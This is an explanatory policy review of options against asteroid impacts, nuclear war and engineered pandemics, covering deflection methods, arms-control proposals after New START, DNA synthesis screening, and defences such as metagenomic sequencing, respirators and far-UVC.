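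The most plausible way to deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation is to explode a nuclear device some distance from it. The X-rays vaporise a thin layer of the near side, and the vapour shoots outwards and pushes the asteroid the other way. This is less likely to shatter the asteroid than an explosion on its surface. In 2024 a team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested the idea by firing X-ray pulses at pieces of quartz and silica about 12 mm wide. From the speeds they measured, they calculated that the method could work on asteroids up to about 4 km across. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from millimetres to kilometres, and a full test would breach the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space.

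### Breaking up and evacuation

If there is too little time to deflect an asteroid, a nuclear device could break it apart so that most of the pieces miss. In a 2021 simulation by Patrick King and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a one-megaton explosion two months before impact kept at least 99.9% of the mass of a 100-metre asteroid from reaching the Earth. With less time, the pieces would not spread out enough, and a larger asteroid could leave fragments that are still dangerous. The crater on Dimorphos suggests that a hard blow meant to deflect a loosely packed asteroid might break it up by accident.

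Evacuation suits small objects that astronomers find late. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured some 1,500 people, many through broken windows. A few hours' notice and advice to stay away from glass would have prevented most of those injuries. Evacuation cannot protect people from a global loss of sunlight after a large impact. They would need stored or alternative food, and perhaps refuges.

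### 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first serious test of the warning procedures. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. By late January, astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide and had a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

Two international groups had agreed in advance what to do. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a notice when an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. It did so on 29 January 2025. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a group of space agencies, starts to consider missions when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years. Preparations on the ground should begin when an object wider than 20 metres reaches a 10% chance of impact within 20 years.

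NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to a few thousandths of a per cent within a week. A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal. Suppose the Earth takes up a hundredth of the strip of space through which the asteroid might pass. If new observations rule out half the strip but leave the Earth inside it, the chance of impact doubles from 1% to 2%, even though the asteroid will most likely miss. The chance falls to nearly zero once observations rule out the part of the strip that contains the Earth.

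Observation and public notice both worked in this episode, but space agencies didn't face the harder decision of whether to start building a spacecraft before they knew they needed one. They would have had to start if the chance of impact had stayed at 3%, because the asteroid was becoming too faint for most telescopes and would not return until 2028. By the rule above, a push in 2028, four years before the possible impact, would have needed to change the asteroid's velocity by about 17 mm per second. Later measurements put the asteroid's width at about 60 metres, so it has perhaps a sixteenth of the mass of Dimorphos, and a second DART might have been enough if it had been ready. In February 2026, officials said that no means of deflection was available yet, according to The Washington Times.

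### Could someone aim an asteroid at the Earth?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised the main objection to deflection in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994). A device that can push an asteroid off a collision course could also put a harmless one on course to hit the Earth. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so opportunities for misuse would be more common than the need for defence. Large natural impacts are so rare that even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the danger the device was meant to remove. Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to keep searching for dangerous asteroids but thought it premature to build a deflection device before anyone had found a threat.

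One reply is that aiming is harder than deflecting. A defender succeeds with any miss, while an attacker must bring the asteroid to the Earth at exactly the right time. The attacker also needs much more force, unless a suitable asteroid already happens to be coming very close. To shift an asteroid by the distance to the Moon over ten years takes a change of about 40 cm per second, or 150 times what DART achieved. An asteroid 1 km wide has nearly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the attacker would need the equivalent of more than 40,000 DARTs. This seems to me<br>

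 a good answer where kinetic impactors are concerned. It is weaker against nuclear devices, which push much harder, and against a patient attacker who uses a close pass by a planet to magnify a small change.

Another reply is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It takes years to arrive, astronomers everywhere can see it coming, and a large one would harm the attacker too. States with the necessary rockets already have faster ways to destroy a city. But this reply only applies to calculating leaders, and Sagan and Ostro also worried about irrational ones. Other countries could push the asteroid away again, but only if they had their own deflectors.

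The case for waiting has grown stronger for the largest asteroids, since about 95% of them have been found and none are on course to hit Earth. A standing fleet of nuclear deflectors would therefore guard mainly against the few not yet found and against comets. A possible compromise is to study only methods that cannot steer an object accurately, such as ones that scatter it. Smaller impactor spacecraft carry little risk of misuse on this scale and would have been useful against 2024 YR4.

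Even a well-intentioned attempt to deflect an asteroid can endanger people. The possible impact sites of asteroid 2024 YR4 formed a line from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. A deflection that was too weak would have moved the impact point along that line, perhaps from one country to another. Governments would need to agree beforehand on who decides and who pays if a deflection fails.

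### Why the list is nearly complete

Compilers can be unusually confident that they have not missed a major kind of option against asteroid impacts, because a single mechanism produces the harm. Engineers have suggested many other methods, including lasers that boil off the asteroid's surface, motors attached to it, and paint that alters how sunlight pushes on it, but all of them work by changing its speed. A new proposal will probably be another way to do this, and although it may be cheaper or faster, it would not show that a category is missing.

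Asteroids also don't adapt to the defences planned against them, as a hostile state can. The exception is the deliberate misuse that Sagan and Ostro described, which is also the part of the subject that is hardest to settle by calculation.

Finally, the data are public. According to NASA, observers had sent almost 500 million observations of near-Earth objects to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for them, by August 2025. Anyone with the skill can recalculate an orbit or check whether a proposed mission would work, so someone is likely to notice a mistake or an omission.

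The list of institutional options is less complete. Physics does not determine who should pay for a spacecraft that may never fly, or which body should order a launch at a 3% chance of impact. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that a lack of staff, resources and structure could keep the agency from meeting its long-term planetary defence goals. A compiler looking for missing entries would do better to start with institutional options than with more deflection methods.

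## Options against nuclear war

Nuclear-armed states react to each other's defences, so a measure that makes one country safer may lead a rival to build more weapons, or to launch them sooner in a crisis. Anyone listing options against nuclear war therefore has to ask whether each one would lower the risk at all.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, published part of such a list in 2023. Its entries are "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing nuclear risk but less specific than a single intervention. Limiting the size of arsenals is an intermediate goal, for example, and lobbying for a particular treaty is an intervention that would serve it. The full review would have had four groups of goals:

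- lowering the odds of a nuclear conflict, or of any other detonation outside a test
- changing how a conflict unfolds, so that it does less harm
- improving survival and recovery, for example by producing food in a nuclear winter
- cross-cutting work, such as building up the field of people who study the problem

The first three groups roughly match the layers of prevention, response and resilience.

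Rethink Priorities estimated the chance of a nuclear conflict at about 1% a year, which implies a 25% chance of at least one between 2022 and 2050. Its plausible range of 0.3% to 3% a year implies a chance of 8% to 57% over the same period. It thought that even a severe nuclear war would be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, but that the chance was high enough to make nuclear war one of the largest sources of existential risk.

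### The ratings and their limits

The published part of the review covers only the first group. For most goals, it includes guesses at how hard progress would be and how much that progress would change nuclear risk.

| Goal | Effect on nuclear risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent wars that involve a nuclear-armed state | Major reduction | Hard |
| Complete nuclear disarmament | Major reduction | Almost impossible |
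| No-first-use pledges | Small reduction | Moderately hard |
| End one person's sole authority to launch | Small reduction | Moderately hard |
| Lower alert levels | Moderate reduction | Moderately hard |
| Better early warning | Moderate reduction | Somewhat hard |
| Fewer warheads on each missile | Major reduction | Moderately hard |
| Fewer nuclear accidents | Major reduction | Moderately hard |
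| Hotlines between all nuclear powers | Moderate reduction | Moderately hard |
| Prevent or limit the growth of arsenals | Moderate or major reduction, with doubts | Moderately hard, with doubts |

The two authors say they put little work into these guesses. One of them began the research in 2021 and then moved to other topics. They finished a rough version in 2022 and published it as a blog post in 2023, warning that it fell short of the organisation's usual standards and might contain errors. They wrote most of it before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They did even less research on the later entries, which are the table's rows from alert levels downwards, and the ratings there are mostly one author's personal views. Four of the six goals that they rated as a major reduction are in these rows, so the table is better used as a checklist than as a ranking.

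### Arms limits since New START

A limit on weapons can make a war smaller, and a well-designed one also makes it less tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. Twenty missiles could destroy all 100 of the enemy's, along with their 1,000 warheads. If each missile carried one warhead, the attacker would need 200 missiles but have only 100, so neither side would gain much by firing first or lose much by waiting.

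Limits also need verification, because a country that suspects cheating will plan for the worst. Each side can count the other's silos and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, so the two sides have to exchange data and let inspectors in.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) recounts that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped the data exchanges, although both sides said they still observed the limits. The treaty had therefore lost most of its verification before it expired on 5 February 2026.

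President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not accept. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, and Fox News reported that China was projected to have about 1,000 by 2030.

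American and Russian negotiators agreed in February that arms control talks should start soon. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and released a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on arsenals. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

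A voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for all three countries could substitute for a treaty. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who notes that China would be unlikely to exceed this number even if it loaded every launcher it has. The Council warned that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. Satellites would help, since launchers are easier to count than warheads. But a limit on launchers alone would still let each country put more warheads on its existing missiles, which would make a first strike more tempting.

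### More time to decide

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A president who wants to launch before incoming warheads reach the silos has only minutes to decide, and may be acting on a false alarm. Lowering alert levels, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, would make a launch that quick impossible. The usual objection is that both sides might race to put the warheads back in a crisis, leaving the slower one more vulnerable than before.

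The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Requiring a second official's consent would protect against a leader who is unstable or badly informed. It would not help if both officials believed the same false warning, which may be why Rethink Priorities expected only a small reduction in risk. The leaders at Shenzhen agreed on no steps to manage nuclear risks, including on alert levels or launch authority, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

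Better early warning addresses the same problem by making false alarms rarer. Suppose that a surprise attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, and that a system which never misses an attack also gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If better software made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9% would be real, which is a great improvement, but most alarms would still be false. Officers who had never seen the new system fail might also trust it more than they should.

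AI in warning systems could lower the risk of nuclear war by becoming very good at detecting attacks, or raise it by detecting an attack that isn't happening. *How to save the world*, a handbook on existential risks by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, includes both possibilities in a diagram of how such risks interact. A sensible safeguard would be for people to check any alert from an AI system against a separate sensor before it reaches the president.

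Governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons by itself, but they have not formally renounced it, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden did affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The centre thinks AI may offer better prospects for agreement than other nuclear issues, and it expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement made now to remain useful for years. That seems plausible for command systems, which armed forces change cautiously, though an agreement would have to cover warning and planning software as well as the launch itself.

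### Pledges and crisis communication

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. If rivals believe it, they have less reason to fear a sudden strike or to launch early. China has long had such a policy, and in a 2025 white paper it proposed that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council adopt it. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, critics call the proposal unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. Rethink Priorities noted that allies who rely on American protection might face more conventional attacks, or have to make concessions to avoid them. A pledge would be more convincing if the state also gave up the weapons and alert levels it would need for a first strike.

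Crisis communication requires less of governments, and more of it already exists. The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, and each has a risk reduction centre staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that the country's raised defences were not aimed at Russia. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States, though it chose to notify Washington before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a three-way notification agreement and a Chinese risk reduction centre among the more feasible next steps.

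Xi suggested mechanisms for crisis communication at Shenzhen, but the declaration did not set any up, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. China and the United States last held formal arms-control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape relations between the two countries. If so, crisis channels matter more than their modest cost suggests, although a hotline helps only if someone answers it.

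### After the first nuclear weapon

Once someone has used a nuclear weapon, the aim is to end the war before it spreads to cities and involves thousands of warheads. Both sides can keep communications open and avoid attacking the leaders who would have to order a halt. They can also work out in advance what terms to offer and prepare limited responses, so that a president has options besides giving in or retaliating on a huge scale.

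Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, made the official case for limited responses in August 2026. He worried less about a surprise mass attack on the United States than about a regional war in which someone uses a few nuclear weapons and the fighting spreads. He wanted to give the president more "credible options", and said the administration was reviewing its guidance on using nuclear weapons (Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026)). Critics see the same policy as a step towards fighting such wars, a view reflected in the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

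A small nuclear response might keep a war small, but having one ready might also make a leader more willing to start a war. Rethink Priorities lists reducing the number and prominence of tactical weapons as a goal, so a compiler who used both sources would find similar weapons recommended in one and opposed in the other.

The outcome also depends on what the enemy believes. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, cites research by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who found that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control escalation after even a limited nuclear strike. This belief discourages Chinese leaders from launching a small first strike. It also means American planners could be badly wrong to expect a small reply to a small strike.

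### Is prevention the least promising group?

Rethink Priorities tentatively judged that extra resources would do less good in the first group than in any of the other three, though it still saw promising interventions there. Most of its reasoning is unpublished, but it referred readers to Founders Pledge, which has made a similar case for work on what happens after first use.

Most of the danger to civilisation comes from the largest wars, so keeping a small nuclear war from growing could be very valuable. Experts also have almost no experience of nuclear war against which to test their theories. A funder who can't tell which strategy works best has reason to support several, including some that would help if prevention failed, as the near misses of the Cold War suggest it could.

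The third part of the case is neglect. Founders Pledge searched a database of grants and estimated that at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic money for nuclear issues went to work on what happens after the first use of a nuclear weapon. It thought politics explained much of this. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the charity that people on the left avoid the subject because the idea that nuclear war can be controlled could justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove.

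The grants suggest that escalation control is far more neglected than the category as a whole. Founders Pledge confidently placed about $13.5 million of grants in this category. About $8 million paid for research on the effects of nuclear war, mainly on the climate, and $4.5 million for work on emergency food. Only about $1 million went to controlling escalation and to rules for command systems. This supports the charity's decision, in its later guide for donors, to prioritize controlling escalation and limiting and ending wars.

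A reader of Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* objected that spending on these problems would rise sharply once a war began, so past neglect makes the need look greater than it is. This is a fair point about food, since a famine would take months to develop, but it is much weaker for escalation, which could be over in hours. Prevention has also lost money because the MacArthur Foundation, a major funder, has left the nuclear field. But even if funding for prevention had halved, it would still be at least fourteen times the funding for work on what happens after first use.

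Arms-control specialists give prevention a higher priority. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, called on the five main nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiated a successor to New START. He pointed out that presidents since John F. Kennedy had reached agreements. The record gives this some support. The American and Soviet leaders declared in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won, and within six years their countries had agreed to eliminate one class of missiles and make deep cuts in others.

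Rethink Priorities put arms limits in the first of the four groups, but a smaller arsenal also limits how destructive a war can become, which is the aim of the second. The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. Rethink Priorities thought that preventing the growth of arsenals was more neglected than disarmament and might have easier gains left, and Kimball's freeze would prevent that growth. The expiry of New START has since made this goal more urgent.

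The best reply to Kimball is that a good agreement may be out of reach. Perry World House doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions. Before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) set a modest test, which was a commitment to sustained dialogue among experts, with clear instructions to start it. The leaders made the commitment in general terms but published no such instructions. For a donor with a few million dollars, research on controlling escalation therefore looks like the better choice. The choice is less clear for the American, Russian or Chinese government, which could agree to a freeze at little financial cost.

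### When the direction of the effect is in dispute

Founders Pledge lists missile defence among its options for after the first use of nuclear weapons, because it could stop some of the missiles. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, lists preventing reckless missile-defence programmes as a goal. The disagreement matters now because Trump announced a large expansion of American missile defences, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025.

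A small missile defence could stop a single accidental launch, or a few missiles from a country with a small arsenal. A larger one may alarm a rival. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and expects 10% of them, or 30, to survive a first strike. If its enemy can intercept 30, the country can no longer retaliate. It can restore its deterrent by doubling its arsenal to 600, so that 60 survive and 30 get through. The defence has led to 300 more warheads, all of which the country could use in a war that started some other way. Missile defence can also prevent agreements. In 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over American plans for missile defence (Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*).

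Reducing arsenals can also either lower or raise expected deaths. Suppose there is a 1% annual chance of a war that would kill 1 billion people, or 10 million expected deaths a year. If cuts halve the death toll but weaken deterrence, so that the chance of war rises to 1.5%, expected deaths fall to 7.5 million. If the chance rises above 2%, the cuts do more harm than good. Nobody can measure deterrence well enough to say whether cuts are more likely to help or harm. Founders Pledge quotes an analysis by James Scouras, who wrote that we often don't know whether measures such as arsenal reductions would have a net positive or negative effect.

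Rethink Priorities warns of this problem in its review, but the ratings don't show it well. For the entry "Increasing or decreasing the accuracy of nuclear weapons", it predicts a moderate reduction in risk without specifying which change would produce it. More accurate weapons can destroy a target with a smaller explosion, but they also make it easier to destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike.

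Compilers can deal with some of these disputes by dividing an option into parts. Removing extra warheads from silo-based missiles makes a first strike less tempting, whereas scrapping submarines that an enemy can't find might make it more tempting, although both count as reductions. Where a dispute remains, the entry should record how the option could lower the risk, how it could raise it, and what evidence would help settle the question, such as experts' forecasts of what a policy would achieve. An average score would hide the dispute. If half the assessors give an option +2 and half give it −2, it scores zero, the same as an option everyone thinks is useless. But further research could be very valuable for the first option and would probably be wasted on the second.

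## Options against engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic requires someone who knows how to make a dangerous pathogen, the material to make it, and a long chain of infections. Most of the new rules from 2025 and 2026 concern the knowledge and the material. Defences that slow infection, including some that would work against a pathogen nobody has seen before, have advanced much less.

### Oversight of high-risk research

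Some scientists make pathogens more dangerous to learn which natural strains to worry about, or to test vaccines. These pathogens could escape in an accident or be stolen, or someone could use a published method to make them. Oversight means someone other than the researcher decides whether an experiment is worth that risk.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives an organism more harmful properties and could seriously damage society. The ban includes mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. Researchers must state in writing whether their project could fall under the ban. An independent body reviews borderline cases, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the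 statements that deny any such risk. Scientists whose experiments turn out to be more dangerous than expected must stop and report them within 24 hours, or risk losing federal funding for up to five years.

The policy largely excludes privately funded laboratories, though the government encourages them to follow it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy includes a plan to monitor how AI affects biology.

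Experts disagree about how much risk such a ban removes. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on dangerous, transmissible influenza had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who did such work, replied that this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), critics of the 2026 policy said it could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. A ban is easier to defend where safer experiments could answer the same question, which a review body can judge case by case.

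### Safeguards on AI systems and biological data

AI developers train their systems to refuse to answer dangerous biological questions, and some also run separate software that checks questions and answers and blocks harmful ones. The protection these measures add depends on how much the systems would otherwise help an attacker.

In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models, and the models made no clear difference. The nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND then studied the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*. This makes the result less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice and have released much stronger models since the trial. Better models might have changed little if the novices'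 clumsiness had been the only obstacle.

Few outsiders can check the developers' own assessments. Homeland Security Newswire reported that SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and that SecureBio called this the first external review of its kind.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2, an AI model of DNA released in 2025, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. That year O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of a language model's training text and found that the model resisted considerable later efforts to teach it the subject, although it could still use hazardous information that a user supplied. Filtering is most useful for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot monitor how people use them.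 Both measures remain largely voluntary.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from a company, which screens the order before turning the digital design into physical material. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to Gammack, the head of one supplier, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Guidance from 2024 and 2025 consistently recommends that suppliers verify every customer's identity and more strictly check anyone who orders a sequence of concern (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026, *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*).

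Private companies began this work in the years after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and the American government first issued guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a framework from 2024 with stricter rules, which take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

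- Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- The machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
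- A violation can end a grant at once and bar the recipient from federal funding for up to five years.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover only new machines, and only in the United States.

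American rules can still affect suppliers abroad. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers want their business. Mehta and Hopkins therefore argue that domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). That estimate applies better to a law covering the whole American market than to a policy covering grant holders. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by all gene synthesis providers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

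Mehta and Hopkins report that the European Union expects to adopt a law in 2027 with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, while Britain has only voluntary guidance and New Zealand's bill has stalled. China has no national policy, but its largest suppliers have joined the industry's screening consortium. Most countries rely mainly on export controls for enforcement, which penalise a supplier only for sending dangerous material abroad without a licence (*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*).

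Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would be detected 72% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers were lax would be detected much less often, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers uncertain about this. Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, but tests can measure whether screening software recognises a threat. NTI wants Congress to have NIST include AI-designed sequences in these tests, because checking orders against a database of known pathogens is less reliable for new designs.

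### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing or keeping biological weapons. It matters because governments have far more money and expertise than terrorists. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention has 189 members but no independent inspection body. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining.

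Negotiators spent years designing a system of declarations and visits to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than limits on missiles because vaccine makers and weapons programmes can use the same equipment. Current proposals include a power to investigate suspected breaches, a standing group of scientific advisers, and a return to declarations and visits. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but verification will need the agreement of the states being checked.

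Inspections could be useful even if they often failed. If they had an independent one-in-five chance each year of exposing a secret programme, a ten-year programme would have an 89% chance of being exposed. A state that hid its work well would be less likely to be caught, and the risk of exposure deters only governments that expect consequences.

### Early detection

Infected people shed traces of a pathogen, so laboratories can look for it in sewage or in samples from patients. In 2022, tests for poliovirus found it in London's sewage before anyone developed paralysis, and health officials offered children a booster vaccine. Most wastewater programmes test only for particular pathogens, so they would miss one that nobody had thought to test for.

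Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Chinese scientists identified the virus that causes COVID-19 this way, in fluid from patients' lungs. A new virus is much harder to find in sewage. Suppose it makes up one in 10 million fragments once 1% of a city's people have caught it. A run of 1 billion fragments would then contain about 100 from the virus, but only about one if 0.01% had caught it. Reading more fragments finds an outbreak sooner but costs more. If infections double every three days, finding the outbreak at 0.01% instead of 1% gives about 20 more days to respond.

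Hospital samples contain more of the virus than sewage does, but a patient has to become ill and see a doctor first. The case for testing sewage or travellers is therefore stronger when a pathogen infects people for a long time without symptoms. Targeted wastewater testing is already routine in many countries, while metagenomic programmes are mostly pilots. The British government announced in 2024 that it would extend a London hospital's sequencing of respiratory samples to as many as 30 sites. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the American wastewater programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million. The value of detection also depends on whether officials would act on an uncertain warning.

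### Protective equipment and cleaner air

A respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 respirator cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne particles by 90%. Looser masks offer much less protection when only some people wear them, and only some of the time. In a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and found about 9% fewer confirmed symptomatic cases of COVID-19.

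In a severe pandemic, the first priority would be protecting the people who supply food, water, power and medical care. If a country had 20 million such workers and gave each a new disposable respirator every day, it would need 4 billion for 200 days. With reusable rubber respirators, it would need 20 million and a supply of filters. Hospitals use respirators routinely, but governments would have to pay for large reserves in advance. Many companies that began making masks in 2020 closed when demand fell.

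Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to wear anything. Ventilation replaces the air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet light inactivates airborne pathogens. Engineers measure all three in equivalent air changes per hour. If the air in a room is well mixed, raising the total removal rate from two to twelve air changes per hour cuts the amount of pathogen people breathe to about a sixth. Cleaner air helps less when two people are talking face to face.

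Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared Italian classrooms with and without mechanical ventilation and found at least 74% fewer COVID-19 infections among pupils in the ventilated ones. Ventilation was not assigned at random, so the schools may have differed in other ways.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of a short wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, that barely penetrates living skin or eyes, so lamps can shine into an occupied room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that it reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. The lamps also produce some ozone, which ventilation has to remove. Germicidal ultraviolet light in general has had more modest results in real buildings. In a trial in four Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure, but about 12% fewer in a secondary analysis. A good result in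 a chamber doesn't guarantee fewer infections in a building, because residents can still catch a virus at close range or in a room without lamps.

ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in 2023, but owners can ignore it unless a government writes it into building regulations. According to Rethink Priorities, the far-UVC industry consists mostly of small firms with few customers and unsteady demand. It suggested looking for buyers in factory farming and among people with weakened immune systems. Steady sales would lower prices and keep factories open until a pandemic.

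### Rapid vaccines and drugs

Vaccines and drugs can end a pandemic that other measures only slow. The first trial of a COVID-19 vaccine began about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome, but mass vaccination didn't begin until about eleven months after publication. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a target of having vaccines ready within 100 days. Developers hope to meet it by preparing a prototype vaccine for each family of viruses that might cause a pandemic and adapting it when an outbreak starts. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that a vaccine within 100 days could have prevented about 8 million deaths from COVID-19.

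Manufacturing, trials and distribution could all delay a vaccine, and a prototype vaccine may fail against a pathogen from an unexpected family. mRNA vaccines are the fastest kind to redesign, but in August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Doctors can keep antiviral drugs in stock, which is an advantage if an existing drug works against the new virus. 王 reported that Gronvall called DNA screening only one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

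### Defences that need to know the pathogen

| Option | Must someone know the pathogen? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Mostly, since software looks for known threats | Stricter American rules being phased in |
| Targeted wastewater tests | Yes | Routine in many countries |
| Metagenomic sequencing | No, but analysts must recognise a new threat | Mostly pilots |
| Vaccines | Yes | 100-day target not yet tested |
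| Antiviral drugs | Usually, though some work on several viruses | Few broad ones |
| Respirators | No | Routine in hospitals |
| Ventilation, filtration and far-UVC | No, if it spreads through the air | Little required by law |

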